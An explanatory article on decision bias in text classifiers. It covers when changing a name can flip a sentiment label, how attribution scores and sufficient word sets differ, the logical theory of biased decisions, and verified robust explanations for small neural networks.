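# Decision bias in text classifiers: predictions that rest on a few words, and how explanations expose them

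## Text classifiers, highlighted words and the idea of decision bias

Decision bias is a property of a single prediction from a text classifier, a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. A prediction is biased in this sense if changing only words that should not matter, such as a person's name, could reverse the label. The idea comes from research on logical explanations of classifiers. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) applied it to neural networks that read text in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, and most of their examples are film reviews.

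### From a review to a label

A sentiment classifier for film reviews labels each review as positive or negative. A neural network works on numbers, so an embedding first assigns every word in the vocabulary a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The networks that La Malfa and colleagues built use five numbers per word, so a review of 50 words enters the network as 250 numbers. They trained the vectors on the sentiment task, which draws words that go with the same label closer together. For example, "dreadful" tends to end up near "awful". Names get vectors in the same way, so the name of an actor with many good reviews can end up near words of praise.

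From the vectors the network computes one score per label. If *x* stands for all the vectors of a review and *s*(*y*, *x*) for the score of label *y*, the decision is the label with the highest score:

*M*(*x*) = the label *y* for which *s*(*y*, *x*) is largest.

Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Scores of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative give a probability of about 82% for positive. If a different actor's name lowers the positive score to 1.0, the probability drops to about 62%, but the decision stays the same. If the new name lowers the score to 0.4, the decision flips to negative, and decision bias concerns only this kind of change.

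Three collections of labelled texts recur in this research. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews and human ratings for 215,154 phrases within them. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. The Twitter collection is much larger and rougher, with 1.6 million training messages labelled by their emoticons instead of by people, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sentiment140"*.

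La Malfa and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before it, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to each run of neighbouring words. The networks had three to six layers and no more than about 20,000 adjustable parameters. The researchers kept the word vectors short so that verification software could still prove statements about the networks. Test accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%, depending on the dataset and the network. BERT, a far larger model from 2018, is trained first on unlabelled text and then on a labelling task. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and its internal vector for a token depends on the tokens around it.

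GPT-style models predict the next token of a text, so they need some adaptation before they can classify. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, put each review in a prompt that offers "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They then compared only the scores that GPT-2, an early model of this family, gave to those two letters as the next token.

### Two kinds of highlighted words

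Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a review "positive" often gets the review back with some words highlighted. The highlighting can mean two different things.

It usually displays attribution scores, which are numbers that express each word's share in the prediction, and shades the words accordingly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods for computing these scores, for instance by deleting words or by fitting a simpler model around the text. These methods can disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to one BERT model and one sentence from SST. The word "eastwood" scored highest with one method, lowest with two others and somewhere in the middle with the fourth. A developer who suspected that names were swaying the model could have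 found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

The highlighting can also mark a set of words that is enough to fix the decision. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for minimal sets that lead to the same decision when all the other words are missing. In the strict sense, a sufficient word set is a minimal set that fixes the decision whatever the other words are. La Malfa and colleagues use an intermediate requirement, that the decision must stay the same for every replacement of the other words within a stated range.

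A toy model from *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference easy to see. The model checks a review for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order, and returns a sentiment of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, or 0 if it finds none. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9. The attribution scores in the table are Shapley values, which average how much a word adds to the output over every possible selection of the other words.

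| Word | Attribution score | In the minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.116 | yes |

"Nice" scores three times as high as "very", yet deleting "nice" from this review does not change the prediction, because the model never reaches its rule for "nice". The word's score comes from shortened versions of the review that lack "very" or "good". An attribution score of this kind therefore measures how much a word contributes on average across many versions of the text. A sufficient set instead identifies words that are enough for the prediction in the text as it stands.

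Neither a high score nor membership in a sufficient set shows by itself that a name decided the label. A name can score high whether or not replacing it with another name would change the label. A name in a sufficient set may also be unnecessary, since one prediction can have several such sets. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores only taste and a beer review that reads "Tastes good, refreshing". Either "tastes" with "good" or "tastes" with "refreshing" is enough for the score. Showing that a decision depends on a name requires either ruling out every sufficient set without the name or changing the name and checking the label.

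A highlight may also misrepresent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A highlight on "stupid" and "boring" in a negative review looks right, but the model may have used the director's name. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation need not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions without learning anything about how the model works. Since any explanation simplifies, they recommend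 treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Researchers therefore test highlights on the model. They commonly delete the highlighted words and check whether the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Sun warns that both tests give the model unnatural text, so the output may change because the input is odd, not because the words are important. According to Sun, measuring faithfulness was still an open problem in 2026.

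### Decision bias in one review

Eshuijs and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who is excited to watch a film starring Morgan Freeman but falls asleep immediately. The review is negative and would be just as negative with any other lead actor. Suppose a classifier labels it positive, but the label changes to negative when a little-known actor's name replaces Freeman's. The positive decision is then biased with respect to the name. The name is a protected word here, meaning a word that the analyst has decided should not affect the label. A formal definition of decision bias also requires the analyst to choose which replacements to consider.

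A biased decision can still be correct. If the classifier had labelled the same review negative only because of the actor's name, the decision would be biased even though the label was correct.

La Malfa and colleagues report cases from a fully connected network with 80% accuracy. One is an SST sentence praising Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor for their work on the film *Frida*, and another is about *Austin Powers in Goldmember*. In both, every set of words that guaranteed the decision, whatever allowed replacements were made to the other words, contained at least one protected word. But the network read only ten words of each sentence, and five of the ten in the Hayek sentence belong to the names of people or of the film, so it is not surprising that a name affected the decision. The cases prove that decision bias occurs in a trained network, but they are weak evidence of how often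 it occurs in classifiers that read whole reviews.

In debates about fairness, "bias" means worse treatment of some group of people, which researchers establish by comparing outcomes over many texts. Decision bias concerns a single text and doesn't have to harm anyone. For example, a film title can tip a classifier towards labelling a review "positive" without putting any group at a disadvantage. Bastings and colleagues mention classifiers of toxic comments that rely too heavily on words for people's identities. If such a classifier flagged a harmless comment because of one of these words, the decision would be biased in both senses. But a search for decision bias would miss a classifier that disadvantaged a group through words no analyst had thought to protect.

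In a model's equations, "bias" is a constant. Socher and colleagues describe it as an extra column of parameters that the network multiplies by 1 instead of by values from the text. It shifts the scores by the same amount whatever words the input contains.

### Why test accuracy does not rule it out

A classifier that depends on names does not usually do badly on a test. Suppose an actor's name decides the label of 50 of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set. Even if the classifier got all 50 wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

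Bastings and colleagues provide direct evidence from a planted shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without being what the task is about. They added artificial tokens to copies of real examples, let the tokens determine each copy's label, and mixed the copies into the training data, which made it 20% larger. On test texts with the tokens, BERT and an older type of network, the LSTM, reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models that had never seen the shortcut scored 50%, no better than chance. The models trained with the shortcut therefore clearly relied on the tokens. On the ordinary test sets, which do not contain the tokens, their accuracy was on average at most 0.6 percentage points lower than that of models without the shortcut, a difference too small to reveal the problem.

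Naturally occurring shortcuts can be worse, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same patterns. Some IMDB reviews state a rating, such as "3 out of 10", and Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers learn to largely ignore the rest of such reviews. This improves accuracy on the IMDB test set. Relying on the name of an actor whose films reviewers mostly like can also raise the measured accuracy, as long as the test reviews share that preference.

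### Correlation, reliance and legitimacy

Claims that a word "biases" a classifier often run together three questions which need different evidence:

- Does the word correlate with the label in the data?
- Does the model rely on the word?
- Is that reliance legitimate?

Counting can show whether a word correlates with a label, without any model. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that such a correlation doesn't establish whether changing the word would change the label. In a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

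Eisenstein illustrates this with a simple model of how reviews are generated. Half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, half are positive and half negative, and a number α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. When α is 0.5, three quarters of the pizza reviews are positive, even though the model is defined so that the dish doesn't affect the sentiment of any sentence.

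Conversely, a word can affect sentiment without predicting it on its own. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, "wasn't" alone predicts nothing, yet replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses what a sentence says. Eisenstein concludes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of the actors. Good actors may well appear in better-liked films, but changing an actor's name in a given review should not change its sentiment.

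Reliance on a word is a property of the model, and the way to detect it is to change the word and see whether the prediction changes. A correlation in the training data allows a model to rely on a word, but two models trained on the same reviews may do so to different degrees. The planted tokens were a special case because the experimenters knew both that the correlation existed and that the models had learned it.

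Whether a classifier can legitimately rely on a word depends on the task, and cannot be determined from the data or the model. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast a director's name with the word "not". If a sentence calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, the label stays positive when his name is blanked out, so a classifier should ignore the name. Even a perfect reader has to take account of "not", because removing it often changes the correct label. But "not" is never enough to determine the label alone, since "not good" and "not bad" both contain it. Joshi and colleagues call such a word necessary but not sufficient. Using "not" together with the words around it is therefore legitimate, but a model that predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears is taking a shortcut.

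Whether a word should affect the label can even depend on the sentence. The title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but Joshi and colleagues point to the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the comparison is the only evidence. An analyst who treated all film titles as protected would count a change of label there as decision bias, although a human reader might well change the label too.

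## When a decision counts as biased

Once an analyst has chosen which words to protect, whether a particular decision is biased is a question of logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) develops the theory for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Its examples are about college admissions, with features such as passing an entrance exam, but a feature can also be the presence of a word in a review.

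Take a toy classifier that checks a review for three words: "funny", "moving" and "Spielberg". It labels the review positive if "funny" is present along with at least one of the other two, and negative otherwise:

positive = funny ∧ (moving ∨ Spielberg)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬, which appears further down, means "not". The analyst protects only "Spielberg".

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

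Darwiche and Hirth define a decision as biased if changing only protected features can change the label. For example, a review that contains "funny" and "Spielberg" but not "moving" is classified as positive. Removing the name, a protected feature, would make the label negative, so the decision is biased.

The classifier labels a review with only "funny" as negative, but adding "Spielberg" would make the label positive. This decision is also biased, even though the review never mentions Spielberg. Similarly, a college makes a biased decision when it rejects an applicant for not coming from a rich hometown. Biased decisions always come in pairs, because the change that turns one input into the other can be reversed. Bias that depends on a missing word is easy to overlook because a highlight can only mark words that are in the text.

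A classifier is biased if it makes a biased decision on at least one possible input. The toy classifier is therefore biased, although only two of its eight possible decisions are.

| Words present | Label | Sufficient sets | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny, moving, Spielberg | positive | {funny, moving} and {funny, Spielberg} | no |
| funny, moving | positive | {funny, moving} | no |
| funny, Spielberg | positive | {funny, Spielberg} | yes |
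| funny | negative | {no "moving", no "Spielberg"} | yes |
| moving, Spielberg | negative | {no "funny"} | no |
| moving | negative | {no "funny"} | no |
| Spielberg | negative | {no "funny"} | no |
| none | negative | {no "funny"} and {no "moving", no "Spielberg"} | no |

Darwiche and Hirth call the sufficient sets in the third column "sufficient reasons". A sufficient set can include the absence of a word, because that is also a fact about the input.

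A necessary characteristic is a fact that belongs to every sufficient set of a decision. For the review with all three words, "funny" is necessary but "moving" and "Spielberg" are not. Changing one necessary characteristic always changes the label, but changing several at once may not. For instance, if a classifier only requires two features to be both true or both false, changing both leaves the label the same.

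### Bias and sufficient sets

A decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient sets contains a protected feature (Darwiche and Hirth, Theorem 4).

If a decision has a sufficient set with no protected features, such as {funny, moving} for the three-word review, then adding or removing protected words cannot reverse the decision, because the set stays intact and determines the label.

For the other direction, suppose every sufficient set contains a protected feature. If the unprotected facts about the review were enough to fix the label, removing the superfluous ones would leave a minimal sufficient set with no protected feature, which contradicts the assumption. The unprotected facts therefore do not fix the label, so some change to the protected features alone reverses it.

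The sufficient sets of a biased decision can contain different protected features. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob is a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so his two sufficient sets are {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich hometown}. His admission is biased, but changing only his sex or only his hometown would not affect it, while changing both would get him rejected. Similarly, if a sentiment classifier responds to either "Steven" or "Spielberg", a tester who removes the two words one at a time will see no change in the prediction.

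By Theorem 5, a classifier as a whole is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has at least one sufficient set with a protected feature. If the classifier is biased, it makes at least one biased decision, and by Theorem 4 every sufficient set of that decision contains a protected feature.

The converse is more surprising, because an unbiased decision can reveal a biased classifier. The set {funny, Spielberg} is a minimal sufficient set for the unbiased decision on the three-word review. Because it is minimal, "funny" by itself does not guarantee a positive label, so some review containing "funny" must be negative. The review with only the word "funny" is one. Adding "Spielberg" to it completes the sufficient set and makes the label positive. These two reviews differ only in the protected word, so both decisions are biased. The same steps work for any classifier and produce a pair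 of inputs that demonstrates the bias.

An analyst who looks at only one decision may miss the classifier's reliance on "Spielberg". For example, the only sufficient set for the review with "funny" and "moving" is {funny, moving}, which contains no name.

Classifier bias is a very weak property, because one biased decision among all possible inputs is enough. A classifier that gives a name only a tiny weight can still be biased if some odd combination of words puts an input right on the boundary between the labels. It is usually more useful to ask how many decisions are biased. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) gives a formula that describes all the biased decisions. The formula takes the inputs with a given label and removes those that would keep the label whatever their protected features were. For the toy classifier's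 positive decisions, removing funny ∧ moving from funny ∧ (moving ∨ Spielberg) leaves funny ∧ ¬moving ∧ Spielberg, the one biased positive decision in the table.

Darwiche and Marquis also apply the formula to a larger admissions classifier with five features. The only protected feature is whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits 12 of the 32 possible applicants, and 6 of those 12 would be rejected if their hometown were not rich. The formula also works for narrower questions, such as which applicants who failed the exam got in only because of a rich hometown. Those applicants must have both good grades and work experience.

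### What one explanation can prove

A decision can have several sufficient sets, so finding one that contains a name does not prove bias. If an explanation tool returned only {funny, Spielberg} for the three-word review, its user would wrongly suspect that the name determined the label.

The misleading sets can outnumber the others. In the five-feature admissions classifier, an applicant called Robin meets all five conditions. Three of the five sufficient sets for Robin's admission include the rich hometown, but the decision is unbiased because the other two do not. Scott differs from Robin only in having applied before. Scott's admission is biased because all four of its sufficient sets include the hometown.

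Testing a highlight on its own can lead to the same mistake. Suppose someone keeps only "funny" and "Spielberg" from the three-word review. The label stays positive, but it turns negative when they also remove "Spielberg". The decision on the shortened review is therefore biased, while the decision on the original is not, because "moving" makes the name unnecessary. Deleting a word can thus make an unbiased decision biased without changing the label.

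A tool that lists several sufficient sets may still miss the one that shows a decision is unbiased. Darwiche and Hirth point out that an earlier algorithm for finding sufficient sets skips some that are redundant for describing the classifier. In their example, adapted here to film reviews, a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "clever" and "Spielberg", or if it contains "moving" but not "Spielberg". A review with all three words has the sufficient sets {clever, Spielberg} and {clever, moving}. The second is redundant because the two rules already cover every positive review. If the algorithm skips it, the only remaining set contains "Spielberg", and an unbiased decision looks biased.

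A single sufficient set without protected words proves that a decision is unbiased. To prove that it is biased, one must either know all the sufficient sets or find a change to the protected words that reverses the label. Looking for such a change takes one test if there is only one protected word, but with 20, each of which can be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations to try.

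Equivalently, a decision is biased exactly when at least one of the minimal changes that can reverse it involves only protected words. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes these changes alongside the minimal sets that guarantee a decision. For the three-word review, the two minimal changes are removing "funny" and removing both "moving" and "Spielberg". Neither involves only protected words, so the decision is not biased.

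### The complete reason

A decision can have too many sufficient sets to list, even when the condition behind them is short. For example, if a classifier requires at least one word from each of 20 pairs, a review that contains all 40 words has 2²⁰ sufficient sets, more than a million.

Darwiche and Hirth call such a condition the complete reason for a decision and define it as the statement that at least one of the decision's sufficient sets holds. For the three-word review, this is (funny ∧ moving) ∨ (funny ∧ Spielberg), which simplifies to funny ∧ (moving ∨ Spielberg). For the review with "funny" alone, it is ¬moving ∧ ¬Spielberg. We can recover all the sufficient sets from the complete reason, but we can answer many questions, including whether the decision is biased, without listing them.

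The method starts from a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one feature at a time. For the toy classifier, the diagram first tests "funny" and gives "negative" if the word is missing. Otherwise it tests "moving", and it tests "Spielberg" only if "moving" is missing too. In logical form, the part after the first test is

moving ∨ (¬moving ∧ Spielberg)

Two steps then produce the complete reason:

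1. At each test, add the case in which the label would be the same whether the feature was present or absent. For "moving", this case is simply "Spielberg", and the formula becomes moving ∨ (¬moving ∧ Spielberg) ∨ Spielberg.
2. Delete everything that is false of the review. The three-word review contains "moving", so the part with ¬moving goes, which leaves moving ∨ Spielberg.

Together with "funny", this gives the complete reason. Without the first step, the second would have deleted the only mention of Spielberg, and the result would have been funny ∧ moving, which omits one of the two sufficient sets.

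The test for bias replaces every unprotected fact in the complete reason with "true". The decision is unbiased if the result is always true, and biased otherwise. For the three-word review, the result is true ∧ (true ∨ Spielberg), which holds with or without the name, so the decision is unbiased. For the review with only "funny" and "Spielberg", the complete reason is funny ∧ Spielberg. The replacement leaves only "Spielberg", which is not always true, so the decision is biased.

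Each step handles every part of the diagram once, so the time grows in proportion to the diagram's size, even when the number of sufficient sets grows exponentially. Darwiche and Hirth prove this for decision diagrams and for a broader family of logical circuits. The guarantee applies only once the classifier is in one of these forms, and converting it can take most of the computation.

### Why neural text classifiers do not come in this form

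Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, converted small neural networks into logical circuits. They required all inputs to be 0 or 1, and each unit to output 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each such unit is equivalent to a logical formula. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 when 1.15*A* + 0.95*B* − 1.05*C* is at least 0.52. If *C* is 0, the unit outputs 1 when either *A* or *B* is 1. If *C* is 1, both *A* and *B* must be 1. Joining the units' formulas gives a circuit for the whole network.

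Shi and colleagues' main example was a network that told handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images with 98.74% accuracy. The network's circuit had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, the smallest sufficient set was three white pixels out of 256. When the researchers filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a one, the network still labelled it a zero. So sufficient sets can expose a strange decision rule in a network that does well on its test set.

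Even this setting was close to the practical limit. Converting a single unit is already NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. When Shi and colleagues converted single units with 256 inputs, the circuits grew exponentially with the number of digits kept in the weights. At five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

Neural text classifiers don't meet the assumptions, because their inputs are word vectors made of real numbers and most of their units output a range of values instead of 0 or 1. La Malfa and colleagues therefore kept Darwiche and Hirth's definition of bias but considered only limited changes to the vectors of protected words already in the text. This restriction makes the definition usable for neural networks, but it leaves out most cases where a word's absence causes the bias.

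Searching for sufficient sets directly, without the circuit, is still hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. Finding the smallest change that reverses a label is easier for both models, though only decision trees allow it to be done fast, and it remains NP-hard for neural networks.

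Bassan and colleagues also report the common criticism that requiring a guarantee over every possible input makes sufficient sets too large to be informative. A popular alternative only requires the label to stay the same with some minimum probability when the other features vary at random. This weaker requirement can miss biased decisions. Suppose "moving" and "Spielberg" are each present half the time, independently of each other. A review with "funny" then has a 75% chance of being classified as positive, so at a threshold of 75%, {funny} counts as sufficient for the review with "funny" and "Spielberg". The decision on that review is biased, but the set contains no protected word.

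### What the analyst has to decide

Darwiche and Hirth describe a protected feature only as one that "should not be used when making the decision", and mention gender, zip code and ethnicity. Their theory has no test for which features to protect, so the same decision by the same classifier can be biased or unbiased depending on which ones the analyst chooses. With "Spielberg" protected, the decision on the three-word review is unbiased. If the analyst also protects "moving", both sufficient sets contain a protected word and the decision becomes biased. Protecting more words can add biased decisions but cannot remove any. Few people would protect "moving" in a sentiment task, but the choice is harder for some other emotive words.

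The analyst also has to decide which inputs are possible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with the rule (*m* ∧ *g*) ∨ (*f* ∧ *g*), where *m* and *f* are protected and exactly one of them is true of any real input. For real inputs, the label depends only on *g*. Changing only *m* from true to false reverses a positive decision, so the plain definition would count that decision as biased, even though the changed input cannot occur. The paper instead defines the fairness of a decision through its explanations.

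Film reviews raise a similar problem. If a review says "Spielberg's new film", deleting "Spielberg" leaves the broken phrase "'s new film", while replacing it with another director's name leaves a normal phrase. A classifier might change its label after the deletion but not after any replacement. This counts as decision bias only if the analyst accepts text with the broken phrase as a possible review.

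## Robust explanations that prove reliance on a name

A test for decision bias has to specify which changes to a name it allows. La Malfa and colleagues specify them with word vectors instead of lists of words. They give each word a perturbation set, a region of vectors that may replace the word's own, and use verification software to check whether the label stays the same throughout the region. The software checks all the points at once, so it can prove that no allowed change alters the label. Testing replacements one at a time could not prove this, because the region contains infinitely many points.

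### Which changes to a word count

The simplest perturbation set is the ε-ball, which contains every vector within a distance ε of the word's own:

*B*(*w*) = all vectors *x* whose distance from the vector of *w* is at most ε

The ε-ball comes from image recognition, where a small ε means a slight change in pixel brightness. A distance between word vectors has no such obvious meaning, since a ball of radius 0.05 around the vector for "Spielberg" may contain several other words or none.

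The other perturbation set starts from real words. The analyst chooses a number *k*, finds the *k* words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector, and takes the smallest box that contains them. If each word's vector has five numbers, the box consists of five intervals, each running from the lowest to the highest value among the neighbours.

Two numbers per word are enough to show how this works. Suppose the three closest words to "Spielberg", counting the name itself, have these vectors:

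| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scorsese | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| masterful | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The box runs from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first number and from −0.2 to 0.2 in the second. It contains all three words, but also points that match no word, such as (0.5, −0.2). It also contains "masterful", which is not a name, because names can end up near words of praise.

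A triangle with the three words at its corners would contain fewer points that are not words, but verification software handles boxes more efficiently. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes in most of their experiments. They found *k* easier to interpret and adjust than ε, and verification was faster.

### Robust explanations and their cost

A robust explanation is a set of words *E* that fixes the decision as long as the other words stay within their perturbation sets. If *V*(*E*) stands for all the versions of the text that keep the words in *E* and vary the others within those limits, the condition is

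*M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*) for every *x′* in *V*(*E*)

where *M* is the classifier and *x* stands for the vectors of the original text.

Adding a word to a robust explanation always produces another robust explanation, because keeping more words leaves fewer versions of the text to check. The whole text is therefore always a robust explanation, though a useless one. To find a shorter one, La Malfa and colleagues assign each word a positive number and look for the robust explanation with the smallest sum, which they call an optimal robust explanation. If every word has the same number, this is a robust explanation with the fewest possible words. An optimal robust explanation cannot contain a superfluous word, since removing it would lower the sum, so it is a minimal sufficient set for the changes the analyst allows.

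Without limits on the changes, the method would usually return the whole text. The sufficient sets of Darwiche and Hirth must fix the decision for every possible input. For a network that reads word vectors, those inputs include vectors far from any word, and moving a single vector far enough can often outweigh the rest of the review. No word can then be left out of the explanation. Even under fairly tight limits, the smallest robust explanation can be the whole text, as La Malfa and colleagues found at ε = 0.1 for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings".

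The limits allow shorter explanations, but every result then depends on the limits chosen, so a decision can be unbiased at *k* = 10 and biased at *k* = 50.

### A single query settles the question

La Malfa and colleagues adapt the definition of a biased decision to these limits. Let *R* be all the words of the text that are not protected. Their Definition 4 then amounts to this:

the decision is biased if *M*(*x′*) ≠ *M*(*x*) for some *x′* in *V*(*R*)

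A decision is biased if some allowed change to the protected words alone reverses the label. By their Proposition 2, this happens exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word. For limited changes, this result is the counterpart of Darwiche and Hirth's Theorem 4.

The proof relies only on the fact that adding words to a robust explanation keeps it robust. Suppose a robust explanation contains no protected words. All its words belong to *R*, so *R* is also a robust explanation. Changing only the protected words therefore cannot reverse the label, and the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, *R* is a robust explanation without protected words.

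Because of this proof, an analyst who only wants to know whether a decision is biased can check *R* instead of searching for explanations. In the sentence about Salma Hayek, this means keeping "Star/producer", "and", "director", "have" and "infused" fixed and letting "Salma", "Hayek", "Taymor", "Julie" and "Frida" vary within their perturbation sets. The verifier either proves that the label cannot change or returns a set of vectors that changes it. Finding an optimal explanation takes many such queries.

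The longer search provides more information. If the decision is unbiased, a search that excludes the names returns a short list of other words that fix the label, which shows the analyst what the decision rests on. The guarantee covers changes to all the remaining words, including the names.

If the decision is biased, the search can show which names are hard to leave out of a robust explanation. To exclude protected words, La Malfa and colleagues set the cost function so that each one has a higher cost than all the unprotected words combined. If the lowest-cost robust explanation still contains a protected word, every robust explanation must contain one. When the protected words all have the same high cost, the lowest-cost explanation also contains as few of them as possible.

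### How the search works

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms that repeatedly query a verifier. The hitting-set algorithm collects changes that reverse the label, then proposes the set of words with the lowest total penalty that contains at least one word from each change. The toy classifier that requires "funny" together with either "moving" or "Spielberg" illustrates the steps. In this example, the review contains all three words, the only allowed change is to remove a word, and every word has the same penalty.

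1. The algorithm proposes the empty set. The verifier finds that removing all three words reverses the label, so an explanation must contain at least one of them.
2. The algorithm proposes {moving}. Removing "funny" reverses the label, so an explanation must contain "funny".
3. The algorithm proposes {funny}. Removing both "moving" and "Spielberg" reverses the label, so an explanation must contain one of these two words.
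4. The algorithm proposes {funny, moving}. The verifier proves that the label cannot change, and the search ends.

The algorithm could also have returned {funny, Spielberg}, which has the same value under its cost function. That result would not show whether the decision is biased, whereas {funny, moving} proves that it is not, because it contains no name.

This method often failed to finish when the perturbation sets were large, so La Malfa and colleagues added a fast random search for changes to only a few words. These narrow down the possibilities more quickly. In the example, finding the changes in steps 2 and 3 first would have led straight to step 4. For the text "insanely hilarious!", the addition reduced the running time from 88 to 9 seconds. For "this one is baaaaad movie!", the improved algorithm took 79 seconds, while the original had not finished after two hours.

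The minimum-satisfying-assignment algorithm instead looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all vary without changing the label, and returns the remaining words as the explanation. At each step it tries both letting a word vary and keeping it fixed, and it drops any branch that cannot improve on the best set so far. In the toy review it can let either "moving" or "Spielberg" vary, but not both, and it must always keep "funny" fixed. To exclude a name from the explanation, the algorithm lets the name vary from the start.

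The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the text, but neither algorithm was always faster. For a tweet about a day of chores, the minimum-satisfying-assignment algorithm took 0.44 seconds and the improved hitting-set algorithm took 1,521 seconds. For a tweet full of abbreviations, the first took 931 seconds and the second took 159.

La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Both give provably correct answers and return a counterexample when a set of words does not guarantee the decision. Marabou is an exact solver for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output 0 otherwise. It was fast on the fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for the convolutional ones. Neurify calculates the range of each unit's possible outputs and handled convolutional networks more efficiently, but it only accepts square grids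 as input, which is awkward for text.

The researchers selected 40 texts from each of SST, IMDB and Twitter, half of them positive and half negative. The SST and Twitter texts had 10 to 50 words and the IMDB texts 25 to 100. The networks were the small ones described earlier. Even so, the running time rose steeply with the size of the perturbation set, as these results for ε-balls show:

| ε | Words in the explanation | Minimum satisfying assignment (seconds) | Hitting sets (seconds) |
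|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 | 64 ± 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 | 340 ± 335 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 | 3,563 ± 3,536 |

The spread is almost as large as the times themselves, so some texts took far longer than others. These times are for complete explanations, each of which requires a search made up of multiple queries. The bias test alone needs only one of those queries.

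### Three biased decisions

Besides the decisions about *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and Salma Hayek mentioned earlier, La Malfa and colleagues report a biased decision on an SST sentence that mentions the philosopher Derrida. In all three cases the network was fully connected and read only the first ten words:

| Words the network read | Perturbation set |
|---|---|
| Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly | box, *k* = 27 |
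| Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida | box, *k* = 375 |
| Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida | ball, ε = 0.05 |

In the third case, "Derrida" was the only protected word, but the search still included it in a set of seven of the ten words: "whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by", "any" and "Derrida". By Proposition 2, changing the vector for "Derrida" by at most 0.05 can therefore reverse the label while the other nine words stay the same.

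These results are proofs about particular networks, so they have no sampling error. They may not reveal a special sensitivity to names, however, because the networks had so little else to go on. The full Hayek sentence praises the film as "a masterful work of art", but the network's input ended at "Frida", before that phrase. The Derrida fragment ends before the main clause, so a human reader could not reliably tell its sentiment either. A network labelling such a fragment may be close to the boundary between positive and negative, where a small change to almost any word could change the label.

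Running the same test on ordinary words would serve as a control. If varying "whether" by the same distance also reverses the label, the decision is fragile in general and "Derrida" has no special role. The Derrida explanation gives some reason to suspect this. It has no superfluous words, so removing "or" or "by" would break its guarantee, just as removing the name would.

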